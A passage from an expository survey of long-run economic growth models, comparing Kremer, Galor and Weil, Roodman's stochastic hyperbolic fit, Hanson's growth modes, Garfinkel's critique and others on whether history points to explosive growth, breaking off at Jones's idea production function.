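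This reply is plausible but hard to test, because all of these things grew along with population. The effect of population may be easier to see in the distant past. In an earlier study of preindustrial England, Lee argued that education and institutional change used to be weaker or absent. He acknowledged that lessons from such a period might no longer apply.

### How the feedback can lower births

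In Kremer's simple model, income per person never rises. His fuller version limits how fast the population can grow, so income per person rises once technology improves too fast for population growth to keep up. He also assumes that people have fewer children once their incomes are high enough, which eventually slows population growth.

Galor and Weil (1997), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, set out to explain that fall in births instead of assuming it. Their model, which became known as unified growth theory, follows an economy through three periods:

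- In the Malthusian period, technology improves slowly and population growth absorbs the gains.
- In the post-Malthusian period, income and population both grow faster.
- In the modern period, income keeps rising while population growth falls.

Western Europe's record follows this pattern. Total output grew by 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1700 and by 0.6% a year between 1700 and 1820, and population growth equaled about two-thirds of output growth in both periods. This share was 40% between 1820 and 1870 and 20% between 1929 and 1990.

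The key to the model is that faster technological change makes schooling more valuable. Children can learn what they need by watching their parents when farming methods stay the same for generations, but when methods change quickly, the parents' knowledge goes out of date and an educated child is better able to work out how to use the new ones. Parents in the model therefore pay for schooling only once technology is improving fast enough.

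Schooling also makes each child more expensive. Once a family is comfortably above subsistence, it devotes a fixed share of its time to children, so

children per parent = time for children / (basic time per child + schooling time per child)

Suppose a parent can spend 20% of their time on children, and each child takes 10% without schooling. The parent has two children, and since each child in the model has only one parent, the population doubles every generation. If schooling takes another 10% per child, the parent has one child and the population stops growing.

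Growth in the model begins much as it does in Kremer's. A larger population speeds up technological progress, which eventually makes schooling worthwhile. Educated workers then speed up progress further, making schooling more valuable still. Births still rise at first, because higher wages let poor parents earn their subsistence in less time, leaving more time for children. Once families are above subsistence, this effect disappears while the demand for schooling keeps growing, so births fall. According to *The Demographic Transition and the Emergence of Sustained Economic Growth*, the interaction between population and technology makes the escape from the Malthusian economy inevitable, although geography affects when it happens.

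England's history is consistent with this mechanism. Average schooling rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–05 to 9.1 years for those born around 1900. Births per thousand women aged 15 to 44 fell from about 154 a year in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century. But schooling and incomes rose together, so these figures cannot show whether faster technological change or higher income led parents to have fewer children. Galor and Weil also chose their model's assumptions to reproduce the broad pattern rather than estimating the model from data, so its match with history is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

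They do not think the model fully applies to countries developing now. Those countries can import technology, so their progress depends much less on the size of their own populations. Imported medicine has also let poor countries' populations grow far faster than Europe's ever did.

For the modern period, the model leaves open whether population keeps growing. If it does, technological progress continues to speed up. If population levels off, income per person settles into steady growth, and if it shrinks, progress slows.

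## Fitting one accelerating curve to world output

Other researchers have fitted the hyperbolic equation, y' = s·y^(1+B), to historical data to estimate the scale effect, B, and the singularity date, whereas Galor and Weil chose assumptions that reproduce the broad pattern of history. The fitting methods range from drawing a line on a graph to simulating histories in which chance events affect all later growth.

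### Drawing a straight line

Taking logarithms turns the hyperbolic solution into a straight line:

ln y = constant − (1/B) · ln(T − t)

Here T − t is the number of years left before the singularity date. A researcher can guess a date, plot the logarithm of output against the logarithm of the years left, and fit a straight line to the points. The slope gives B. Roodman thinks von Foerster and his colleagues probably did this in 1960. He lists five later papers that fitted versions of the same curve to population or GWP, typically without standard errors.

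The line fits well, partly because of how the graph scales time. Roodman's graph puts equal distances between 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before 2047, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as only small deviations from the line. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) describes a version that counts back from 2050, with the years 1250, 1650, 1850, 1950 and 2000 equally spaced. The four centuries after 1250 get the same width as the fifty years after 1950, so a few hundred years of slow growth barely show.

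The choice of date also depends mostly on the latest data points. Moving it from 2047 to 2100 increases the time left from year 1 by less than 3%, but almost triples the time left from 2019.

*Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research* (2017), a preprint, plots 1/GWP against the date instead. Hyperbolic growth gives a straight falling line on this plot if B is exactly 1. The preprint finds such a line, with a recent turn towards slower growth, and concludes that the three periods of unified growth theory never existed. That conclusion is too strong, because the method assumes a value for B instead of estimating it, and a line that looks straight does not show that separate periods would fit worse. In Roodman's data, every value of 1/GWP since 1913 is less than 3% of the value for the year 1, so modern growth is almost invisible on a plot that goes back to the year 1.

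Fitting a single curve also assumes that output follows one fixed path, with errors scattered around it. If a plague cuts output, the model implies that the economy will return to its old path, as if the loss of people and skills had no effect on later output.

### Regressing growth on size

Kremer's method, nonlinear least squares, avoids this by explaining each observation from the one before. The equation is

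growth rate between two dates = s·y^B + δ + error

where y is the level at the earlier date and δ is a constant. A computer searches for the values of s, B and δ that make the squared errors as small as possible. An economy that a plague has shrunk now starts again from its lower level. Nobody has to choose a singularity date in advance, and the method produces standard errors.

The model's weakness is its error term. Suppose output starts at 1 and grows each period at a rate of 50% times its level. A shock raises or lowers growth by 30 percentage points in the first period, and no other shocks follow.

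| After period | Bad shock | No shock | Good shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 2.63 | 3.42 |
| 3 | 3.76 | 6.07 | 9.27 |

After one period, the good and bad outcomes are equally far from the middle one. After three, the good outcome is 3.2 ahead and the bad one only 2.3 behind, because the feedback has magnified the early luck. Errors over a long gap should therefore have a longer upper tail than errors over a short one. Nonlinear least squares adds the same kind of error to both, so applying the model to two successive five-year periods gives a different result from applying it once to ten years.

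### Letting shocks feed into later growth

Roodman's paper bears the date 15 June 2020. He posted it on arXiv, a preprint server, only in May 2026, and its data stop in 2019. To repair the error term, he uses a stochastic differential equation, which describes change over an instant and includes chance:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

The equation has three parts:

- s·Y^(1+B) is the feedback, in which output adds to the sources of later output. B is the scale effect, as before.
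- δ·Y is depreciation. When δ is negative, the economy loses a fixed fraction of its productive capacity each year.
- The last term is the shock. dW is a tiny random step that averages zero, and σ sets how much it matters.

Each shock changes Y, and Y determines the growth that follows, so a shock such as a plague also affects later growth. The equation works for gaps of any length between dates, because every gap is made up of the same tiny steps. This matters because the first two dates in the series are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart.

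The square root makes the equation solvable. In the simple hyperbolic equation, the variable X = Y^(−B) falls steadily to zero at the singularity date. With shocks and depreciation, X fluctuates, but it follows an equation that economists already use in finance, and the probability of each future value of X has a known formula.

The disadvantage is that the formula ties the size of the shocks to B. Roodman warns that this could distort his estimate of how random history has been, and it appears to do so for recent decades. His preferred estimates imply that, at the 2019 level of GWP, the shocks in a single year have a standard deviation of about 10% of output. In his annual data since 1950, growth stayed between −0.7% and 7.3%.

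Roodman chooses the parameters by maximum likelihood. World output in his series was $274 billion in 1500 and $350 billion in 1600. For any trial set of parameters, the formula takes the 1500 figure and gives a probability distribution for output in 1600. The trial set scores well on this step if $350 billion is a likely value under that distribution. He combines the scores for all the steps, giving less weight to ancient data, and keeps the parameters with the highest total.

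To compare the two methods, he simulated histories with a B of 0.552 and tried to recover it from 36 observations of each. The maximum-likelihood estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05 and almost no bias. Those from Kremer's method, nonlinear least squares, had a standard deviation of 0.136 and were 0.019 too high on average. As he acknowledges, theory guarantees that his method will do better on histories generated by his own model. But the exercise also shows that Kremer's method can easily miss B by more than 0.1 even with perfect data.

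GWP is the only variable in the equation, so it has to represent people, capital and technology together. Roodman justifies this partly with the mathematical result that when a model with several inputs explodes, all the inputs diverge at the same moment and each comes to follow a one-variable equation like his. But that result applies close to the explosion. For most of the twelve thousand years in his preferred data, the economy was Malthusian, and its behaviour depended on both population and income. Rising income increased the population, which then lowered income again.

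### Four samples and four dates

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of his GWP series. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Data | Observations | B | Median singularity year |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, annual after 1950 | 100 | 0.518 (0.028) | 2060 (9) |
| From 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 38 | 0.629 (0.041) | 2041 (7) |
| From 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 97 | 0.429 (0.042) | 2073 (14) |
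| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 35 | 0.552 (0.049) | 2047 (8) |

The median year is the year by which GWP has reached infinity in half of the possible futures that start from its 2019 level. Its standard error measures uncertainty about the median itself, and random shocks scatter individual futures around that median. The forum post *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that the model gives a 50% chance of growth reaching 30% a year by 2043, but cautions that Roodman does not literally believe the extrapolations.

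All four fits reject exponential growth decisively. That rules out only a single underlying growth rate since prehistory, which hardly anyone would defend.

Roodman "mildly" prefers the last sample, for two reasons. First, he thinks the start date should come after the development of language 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, because until then a new tool may have spread no faster than the descendants of the people who made it. Second, the model gives an odd result when fitted to the full series, which covers a million years and uses annual data after 1950. An economy at the starting level has a 98% chance of never taking off, and only one of 99 simulated histories took off. Either humanity was very lucky, and people are around to study growth only because of that luck, or the model leaves out something important. Roodman says the model is surely incomplete.

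His other reason for using every tenth year is that it removes most of the bias from booms and recessions. Output that is unusually high one year tends to fall back towards its trend in the next few. In annual data, this can look like evidence that a larger economy grows more slowly, which would lower the estimate of B.

This is a reasonable argument, but the choice brings the median date forward by 19 years in the longer series and 26 years in the shorter one. It also removes about 60 of the best-measured observations, which makes it harder for statistical tests to detect a bad fit.

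The preferred date is also early because the model calculates growth from the size of the economy alone. At the 2019 level of GWP, the fitted equation gives growth of about 7% a year, but actual growth that year was 2.9%. With the same B, an economy growing at 3% has 61 years left, which puts the date around 2080. Much of the difference between 2080 and 2047 therefore comes from assuming growth will immediately return to the curve.

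Davidson points out that many simple curves other than Roodman's equation also predict explosive growth within a few decades when fitted to the same data. Growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred, so any curve that continues the pattern reaches 30% soon. The agreement among the curves is weak evidence for the prediction, because they all depend on the same few dates.

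The estimates of B also have implications for research. Suppose that capital, labour and skills together have constant returns, with no fixed input holding them back. Roodman then derives

research elasticity ≈ 2B − 1/(2B)

The research elasticity measures how the yield of research changes as technology improves. At zero, a given amount of output spent on research adds the same amount to technology at any stage of history. A positive value means research gets more productive as technology advances, and a negative value means it gets less productive. The preferred sample gives 0.20, with a standard error of 0.18. The other three give 0.07, 0.47 and −0.31, in the order of the table, so whether research appears to have become more or less productive over the long run depends on the sample. Allowing for a fixed input such as land would also change the conversion.

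### Changing the ancient data

To test how much errors in the early figures matter, Roodman scaled them down and then up by amounts based on the HYDE error ranges. This multiplied the earliest values by 0.37 or 2.7 and left modern values almost unchanged. Scaling down gave a B of 0.492 and a median date of 2050, while scaling up gave a B of 0.616 and a median date of 2043.

These changes are small for such large adjustments, which suggests that a bias affecting all the ancient figures would not matter much. But the check adjusts every early figure smoothly and in the same direction, so it cannot reproduce the irregular disagreement between the published datasets. HYDE and Kremer nearly match for 10,000 BCE but are far apart for 5000 BCE. Roodman did not use HYDE's totals because its compilers fill in dates by interpolation, and he did not want to treat interpolated values as evidence.

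He also replaced his income estimates with De Long's, which lowered B from 0.595 to 0.517 when both series ended in 2000. The scale effect stayed well above zero in every variation he tried.

### Where the model fits badly

Roodman ran 10,000 simulated histories from 10,000 BCE and found that actual GWP stayed mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. This is a weak test of the model because the simulations varied so widely. In one set of twenty, one history exploded by 3000 BCE while others had still not done so by 5000 CE. The test is weaker still because the same data determined the model's parameters.

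As a harder test, Roodman calculated the percentile at which actual GWP on each date fell in the distribution that the model predicted from the previous observation. If the model were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and none would help predict the next.

The two fits with annual data after 1950 clearly fail the test for evenly spread percentiles. Both fits with ten-yearly data pass it, although Roodman says this may be only because they have fewer observations. All four fail the test for independence, including the preferred one (p = 0.007). High percentiles tend to follow high ones and low percentiles tend to follow low ones, so the model treats what were probably long-lasting changes in growth as separate random shocks.

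The industrial revolution is the clearest example. Roodman fitted the model to data up to 1700 only and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the results. He then added the 1820 figure, refitted the model and simulated growth to 1870, and did the same for 1913. Actual output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. If the model were right, the chance of three such results in a row anywhere among the 14 dates he tested would be about 1 in 100. Since 1960 the percentiles have drifted downwards.

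On the logarithmic graph, the industrial revolution looks like a small deviation from the straight line, but it is unlikely under the model that formalises the line, even with a generous allowance for chance.

Roodman also fitted the model to other series, starting in 10,000 BCE and using ten-yearly data after 1950.

| Series | B | Median singularity year, starting from 10,000 BCE | Median singularity year, starting from the latest data |
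|---|---|---|---|
| GWP | 0.552 | 1527 | 2047 |
| World population | 0.558 | 1831 | 2175 |
| World income per person | 1.699 | 6822 BCE | 2028 |
| French income per person | 0.945 | 6674 BCE | 2065 |

The fits to income per person are poor. Income barely changed for thousands of years and then shot up within two centuries. A one-variable equation can match such a sudden rise only with very strong feedback, but feedback that strong should have taken effect much earlier, so half of the simulated income histories explode before 6600 BCE. Roodman had expected problems with this series because income per person does not produce more of itself the way total output can.

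The separate equations fitted to world population, income per person and GWP also cannot all be right. GWP is population times income per person, so if income per person reached infinity in 2028, GWP would have to reach infinity by then too. The fits give no reason to think the GWP equation is the correct one.

The estimate for population is about half the 1.03 that Kremer got from his full data with nonlinear least squares. In the simulations, Kremer's method gave estimates that were only 0.019 too high on average, so its bias probably explains little of the difference. The two studies also cover different periods and weight the observations differently. Both find that growth rose with scale, but together they leave the strength of the effect uncertain by about a factor of two.

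### A probability of 10^−69

In Roodman's preferred fit, the probability that world output never reaches infinity, starting from its 2019 level, is about 10^−69. He had hoped that adding randomness to the model would make an explosion possible but not inevitable.

This number comes from the equation allowing only two outcomes. Either X reaches zero, at which point output is infinite, or X eventually rises without limit and the economy shrinks towards nothing. With GWP in billions of dollars, X fell from about 0.77 in 10,000 BCE to 0.002 in 2019, so it has already covered 99.7% of the distance to zero. Depreciation outweighs the feedback only when GWP is below about $69 million, roughly a millionth of its 2019 level. Avoiding an explosion would therefore take an extraordinary run of bad shocks.

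The equation's form gives zero probability to an economy that grows at 3% indefinitely or one that levels off, whatever the data show. The figure of 10^−69 is the probability that the world economy shrinks to nothing through bad luck, assuming that the only alternative is infinite output.

The number is also unstable. It ranges from about 10^−43 to 10^−153 across the four samples, and the standard error of the preferred figure is almost fifty times the figure. The formula raises a small number to a high power, about 24 in the preferred fit, so modest changes in the parameters cause these swings.

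Roodman's simulations allow for random shocks and errors in the estimated parameters. He notes that they do not allow for the possibility that the equation has the wrong form, which is a much larger source of doubt. If there is even a 1% chance that growth follows a different law under which it never explodes, then the chance of no explosion is at least 1%.

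## One accelerating curve or several separate accelerations

Roodman's equation describes a single process from the first farms to the present, with luck speeding it up or slowing it down. But an economy that grew at one constant rate for thousands of years and then switched to a higher one would also have grown faster when it was larger. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, gives the artificial example of a population that did not grow at all before 1700 and grew by 2% a year afterwards. A regression of growth on size would still find a scale effect, B, significantly above zero. Evidence for a gradual acceleration therefore has to come from before the industrial revolution, the period with the worst data.

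### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson proposed the best-known alternative to a single curve. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divides history into growth modes, long periods of roughly constant exponential growth. He took De Long's preferred output series, which includes the adjustment for new goods, and replaced its oldest population figures with 10,000 people around 2 million BCE and half a million around 750,000 BCE. He then fitted a sum of exponentials to the 54 data points:

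Y = a₁·2^(t/D₁) + a₂·2^(t/D₂) + …

Each *D* is the doubling time of one mode, and each *a* sets that mode's size at time zero. A fast-growing mode can stay negligible for thousands of years before it overtakes the others, after which total output grows at that mode's rate.

A plain sum makes the change from farming to industry too abrupt, so Hanson needed a fourth term, with no obvious historical meaning, to smooth it. His preferred version has three modes and combines them with a different formula:

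C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode, y is the new one and a controls how sharply one replaces the other. If a is 1, the formula is a plain sum. A higher value makes the switch more sudden, and a value near zero spreads it over many doublings of the new mode. Economists call this formula a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form. The table gives Hanson's estimates for both versions. The last column measures how much each mode raised output above what the earlier modes would have produced alone.

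| Version | Mode | Doubling time | Largest from | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of four | Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.7 |
| | Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 7.5 |
| | Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 3.2 |
| | Industry | 15 years | 1903 | over 6.3 |
| CES | Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 |
| | Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
| | Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | over 9.2 |

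The average error was 1.8% for Hanson's sum and 1.7% for his CES version, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The comparison favors Hanson's versions because each has eight adjustable parameters, while a simple hyperbola has two or three.

The fitted value of a is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson argues that farming replaced hunting because hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories made better farm tools.

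The low value also explains why industry becomes the larger part only in 2020. In that year the two modes have equal weight, so the fitted growth rate is the average of industry's 11% and farming's 0.08%, or about 5.5%. Actual growth has been closer to 3.5%, and the adjustment for new goods, about 0.7 points a year, is too small to explain the difference.

Hanson suggests that a new growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, which could explain why fast growth took so long to start. A small fast-growing sector could then exist well before it affects total output. He points to scientific journals, whose number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. At that time, world output took around a century to double.

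### Projecting the next mode

Hanson assumes that the next transition will resemble the earlier ones. In the CES version, each mode grew between 140 and 250 times as fast as the one before. A similar speedup would cut the doubling time from 6.3 years to about two weeks. In his example, a new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 output would have grown by a larger factor than it did from 2 million BCE to 2040.

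The regularity depends on which version of the model Hanson uses. In the sum of four exponentials, which fits almost as well as the CES version, growth speeds up by factors of about 270, 15 and 4. If the next speed-up were also a factor of 4, the new doubling time would be four years instead of two weeks. The CES version has only two speed-ups, so Hanson adds a third by treating the evolution of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled every 34 million years, as the mode before hunting. He acknowledges that brain size does not translate directly into world output.

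The predicted dates for the next transition vary even more. If industry doubles output as many times as hunting or farming did, the CES version puts the transition in 1976 or 1996. Counting only the doublings after a mode becomes the largest moves the date to 2067 or 2075. The sum-of-four version gives 1963, 2032 or 2066. Using the brain mode as the guide gives dates between 2072 and 2162.

Hanson checked the method by refitting both versions to data up to 1900. The sum of four predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES version predicted only 22-fold, because it had industry overtaking farming in 2060. He concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than dates. But industry was already growing in 1900, so this check does not show whether the method can predict a mode that has not yet appeared.

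A harder test is to apply his rule to the farming era. If farming had lasted as many doublings as hunting (8.9, at 909 years each), the switch to industry would have come around the year 3200, almost 1,200 years after the date in his own fit. His projections also changed as he worked on the model. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) gave a next doubling time of between one month and four years. In the abstract of December 2000, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" one measured in days.

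Some of the inputs also rest on very little data. The hunting mode's doubling time comes almost entirely from two population estimates, 10,000 people in 2 million BCE and 4 million in 10,000 BCE. That growth is 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years. Changing either estimate by a factor of two would move the doubling time by only about an eighth. The larger problem is that two transitions, or three if the brains are included, are too few to show how much transitions vary.

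### Garfinkel's case against a long trend

Garfinkel tested what he called the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, the idea that from the start of farming until the twentieth century the growth rate of total output rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy. He found "very little empirical support" for it. The data clearly show faster growth in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but in his view they do not show that this continued an older trend, since a one-off change fits at least as well.

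He mainly objects to the data. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in McEvedy and Jones's atlas. He also analysed the series as if it were accurate, regressing population growth on population from 10,000 BCE onwards and adding later dates one at a time. The estimate of B was not significantly above zero until the data extended to about 1750. For the data up to 1700, its confidence interval ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5.

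In Kremer's figures, population grew less than half as fast after the year 1 as after 1000 BCE, even though it had more than tripled in between.

When longer periods get more weight, however, B is significantly above zero for most of the end dates, but largely because of the slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. Without that observation, which covers the beginning of farming, B is again not significantly above zero until about the industrial revolution. Garfinkel also compared an exponential curve with a hyperbola that had B fixed at 1. The exponential fitted better from 5000 BCE until a couple of centuries before the industrial revolution, and both fitted badly when he included 10,000 BCE.

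Garfinkel then looked at newer archaeological series, including some for China. Researchers build these by counting the charcoal, bones and other remains that radiocarbon dating assigns to each period, then correcting for the greater loss of older material. He read the published graphs and summary figures but did not run his own statistical analysis. Most of the series showed a sharp rise in population, which the researchers often attributed to intensive farming, followed by a long period of little growth or even decline.

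*Neolithic population crash in northwest Europe associated with agricultural crisis* describes a similar history. Population there grew rapidly from about 4000 to 3600 BCE, as farming arrived, then fell until about 3000 BCE. This pattern is hard to reconcile with smooth acceleration in each region, although rises at different times could still add up to a smoother world total. Garfinkel estimated about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon series are useless for this question.

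His other reasons come from economic history. Much of China's growth between 200 and 1800 seems to have come from new crops, reclaimed land and better markets, and little of it from new machines. Preindustrial economies also got nearly all their energy from plants, as food, animal feed or firewood, which limited how much energy each person could use. And growth rates in modern countries differ in ways that population cannot explain. South Korea may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea for much of its history, which suggests that bad institutions can hold growth back for decades and that removing them can speed it up.

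Garfinkel takes an example of a one-off change from the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that expanding trade raised wages in England, which also had unusually cheap coal. This made it profitable to invent machines that saved labour and burned coal, and income from the machines then funded further invention. Garfinkel finds such accounts plausible but doesn't fully accept any of them. His favourite alternative to the hyperbola is messier than Hanson's modes. In it, growth in each era followed no simple pattern but stayed below a rough ceiling that rose between eras.

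### Above zero or equal to one

Roodman replied under Garfinkel's post that the hypothesis was too narrow because it set B to 1. Any B above zero leads to a singularity, so rejecting 1 shows only that Kremer's value was wrong. Garfinkel accepted this and said that, with accurate data, he would count the record from 5000 BCE to 1700 as consistent with the hypothesis if the estimate of B was not significantly below 0.5.

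By that standard, Garfinkel's own regression favors neither view strongly. Its interval includes zero and ends at about 0.5, just short of Roodman's preferred 0.55. The data are too weak to distinguish steady exponential growth from a moderately hyperbolic path, so the failure to find acceleration before 1750 is poor evidence that there was none. Garfinkel also used ordinary error terms, and he acknowledged that Roodman's method might give a different result.

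Roodman and Garfinkel also disagreed about how to judge a fit. Roodman pointed out that any curve, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline, fits history perfectly if an unrestricted error term absorbs the difference. A real test has to specify how the errors should behave, for instance that one error should not help predict the next. Kremer had checked this, so Roodman thought Garfinkel was too dismissive of Kremer's regressions. But Roodman's own model fails the same kind of test. He agreed that growth may have accelerated in episodes, though he had not seen a simple theory that produces them.

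Day and Walter's *Economic Growth in the Very Long Run* presents a formal model of separate growth phases, in which population, technology and social infrastructure interact and economies can switch phases or collapse. They show that the model can generate realistic histories, which is a weaker result than showing that it fits the actual history better than a hyperbola does.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano sided with Roodman on most points. He argued that three exponentials need more parameters than one noisy hyperbola and fit the data after 1500 terribly. He thought people take the three-mode picture seriously mainly because tradition treats the agricultural and industrial revolutions as sharp breaks, and that the evidence for this tradition is no better than the population guesses Garfinkel rejects. Garfinkel replied that there is no reason to expect a transition lasting a few centuries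 to look like a neat sum of exponentials, particularly when maize and potatoes had just spread from the Americas to the rest of the world.

Christiano conceded the point about the year 1. The standard figures show faster population growth after that date than before it, but he thought an error of a factor of 1.5 in that year's total could undermine the comparison. Kremer's series goes from 4 million people in 10,000 BCE to 170 million in the year 1 and 610 million in 1700. If the year 1 figure were 294 million, population would have grown at the same rate in both periods. That is 1.7 times Kremer's figure but well within HYDE's error range.

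They still disagreed about what to assume where the data are inconclusive. Christiano thought the many differences between farming and industrial economies made a sudden change less likely, because separate causes would normally shift at different times. Garfinkel answered that historians believe these changes did happen within the same few centuries, and that some caused others. He considered the two views about equally plausible.

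### A break around 1700, or no takeoff at all

Newer population data have not settled the matter. The physicist Victor Yakovenko finds a clear break in them. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, uses HYDE for the years before 1800 and fits the equation

growth rate = 1/T + N/C

where N is population and T and C are constants. When N is small, the first term dominates and growth is exponential. As N rises, the second term takes over and growth becomes hyperbolic, with a B of 1.

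One pair of constants fits the data from 10,000 BCE to about 1700. Growth is nearly exponential, at about 0.036% a year, until 3000 BCE, then slowly speeds up on a path that would take population to infinity in 3130. (This uses the T of 2,800 years in the paper's body; the abstract gives 2,080.) From 1693 he needs new constants, which raise the growth rate at that date from about 0.09% to 0.39% a year and bring the singularity forward to 2030. The fit after 1700 soon becomes almost purely hyperbolic. Since about 2000, population has fallen below that curve, and he expects a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030 instead of a singularity.

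On this account, von Foerster's fast hyperbola covers only the last three centuries, and the slower acceleration before it was weak for most of the farming era. But whether early growth looks exponential depends on the choice of data, because the growth rate rises much more after 5000 BCE in Kremer's series than in HYDE. HYDE's interpolated dates may also make early growth look smoother than it was.

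Yakovenko attributes the break to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels, partly because carbon dioxide in the air rose in line with population from 1700 to 2000. The date of the break weakens this explanation because, as Garfinkel notes, coal did not matter much for growth until the nineteenth century, and trade and new crops are better candidates for the earlier rise.

Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, reaches the opposite conclusion with a similar graph. He uses the same plot as *Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research*, with population in place of GWP, and finds three falling straight lines:

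| Period | Growth rate at start | Growth rate at end | Date at which the line reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 500 BCE | 0.010% | 0.252% | about 100 BCE |
| 500 to 1200 | 0.066% | 0.123% | 2013 |
| 1400 to 1950 | 0.157% | 1.142% | 2037 |

The singularity dates follow from his fitted constants. Because the last line does not bend around 1800, he concludes that the industrial revolution did not boost population growth and that there was never a takeoff. *Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years* (2017) makes the same argument for a much longer population record.

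His lines show that a sharp bend on an ordinary graph need not mean the process changed, since a hyperbola looks flat for most of its length and then rises steeply. They do not support the stronger claims, however. A straight line through 1800 means that growth stayed on trend, but it cannot show what population would have done without the new technology of the industrial revolution, when growth might have slowed.

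Nielsen also treats slow population growth as evidence against the long period of stagnation in unified growth theory. But in that theory, income per person stagnates, not population.

He calls the data after the year 1 "exceptionally good" because estimates for 400 to 1850 lie within 10% of their average. But many of those estimates come from the same few sources. He also argues that real stagnation would leave random fluctuations in the data, but compilers remove such fluctuations when they draw smooth lines between scattered guesses.

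His first line shows the risk of extrapolation. By 500 BCE it had appeared to fit well for more than nine thousand years, and extending it would have predicted an infinite population within about four centuries. By his figures, growth instead fell by three-quarters over the next thousand years.

### What another acceleration would look like

The descriptions differ most in how much warning people would have of explosive growth. On a single hyperbolic curve with a B of 0.55, growth that starts at 3% would rise to 4.4%, 6.4% and 9.4% after successive doublings of output. It would take about 55 years to reach 30%, so the acceleration would be visible in GWP data for decades.

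A new growth mode could arrive with much less notice. Suppose a sector makes up 0.1% of output and doubles every two years, while the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year. At first the sector adds less than 0.05 points to total growth. After 15 years it makes up a tenth of the economy, and total growth is about 7%. Seven years later it makes up half, and total growth is about 22%. Christiano gives a similar example with an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. If Hanson is right, the growth rates of small sectors are more informative than the growth of world output. *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (AI Impacts, 2020) concludes that growth should be slower than on a hyperbola while the current mode lasts, but could jump if another one begins.

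In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, accepts that Roodman's extrapolation would fail if Garfinkel is right, but expects that a replacement based on growth modes would still leave a good chance of explosive growth this century. His case for AI-driven growth rests mainly on economic theory, so losing the historical curve would weaken it only somewhat. He also needs history to answer people who think constant growth is normal, but two past jumps in growth are nearly as useful for this as a continuous acceleration.

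This answers anyone who rules out faster growth because it would be unprecedented, but it is less convincing as a forecast. Karnofsky sees no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern, and without one, history can't be used to predict when the next mode will start or how fast it will be. Garfinkel thought that someone fully convinced of the episodic view should still put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%, depending on their starting assumptions, but this estimate has no time limit.

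If growth has no long-run pattern, the recent past may be the better guide, and recent growth need not be exponential either. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find that total factor productivity tends to rise by similar amounts each year rather than by similar percentages. In the growth equation, this means B = −1 for productivity, so its percentage growth slows as its level rises. Output could still accelerate if the yearly additions became larger, but a trend of equal additions can't be used to predict when that would happen.

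## Returns to research in semi-endogenous growth models

In Romer's 1990 model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the amount of skilled labour in research. A country with five times as many researchers should therefore see its technology improve five times as fast. The number of scientists and engineers doing research and development in the United States has grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s, but productivity growth has not risen.

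In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) argued that the record of the industrial countries contradicts this prediction, and changed Romer's model to fit that record. Research still produces growth in the revised model, but the long-run growth rate depends on quantities usually set outside the model, above all population growth. Economists call such models semi-endogenous.

The number of researchers grew because both the population and the share of workers doing R&D increased. According to Jones (2002), that share rose from about a quarter of 1% of US workers in 1950 to more than three-quarters of 1% in 1993. The share of adults who had completed high school also rose, from under 25% in 1940 to more than 80% in 1993. Yet *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) puts US growth at roughly 2% a year for the past 150 years, although either change might have been expected to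 speed it up.

### The idea production function

Jones's change is easiest to see in the idea production function, the equation for how research adds to technology:

A' = c·A^φ·I^λ

A is the level of technology, A' is the amount added to it per year, I is research input (for example, the number of researchers) and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well research runs in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as much. If it is below 1, they find less than twice as much because some of them duplicate one another's work.

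The exponent φ measures how past ideas affect new ones. Romer's model has φ = 1 and λ = 1, so each researcher adds a fixed percentage to technology. At φ = 0, each adds a fixed amount, which becomes a smaller percentage as technology advances. If φ is negative, the amount itself shrinks, perhaps because people found the easy ideas first.

Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = c·I^λ / A^(1−φ)

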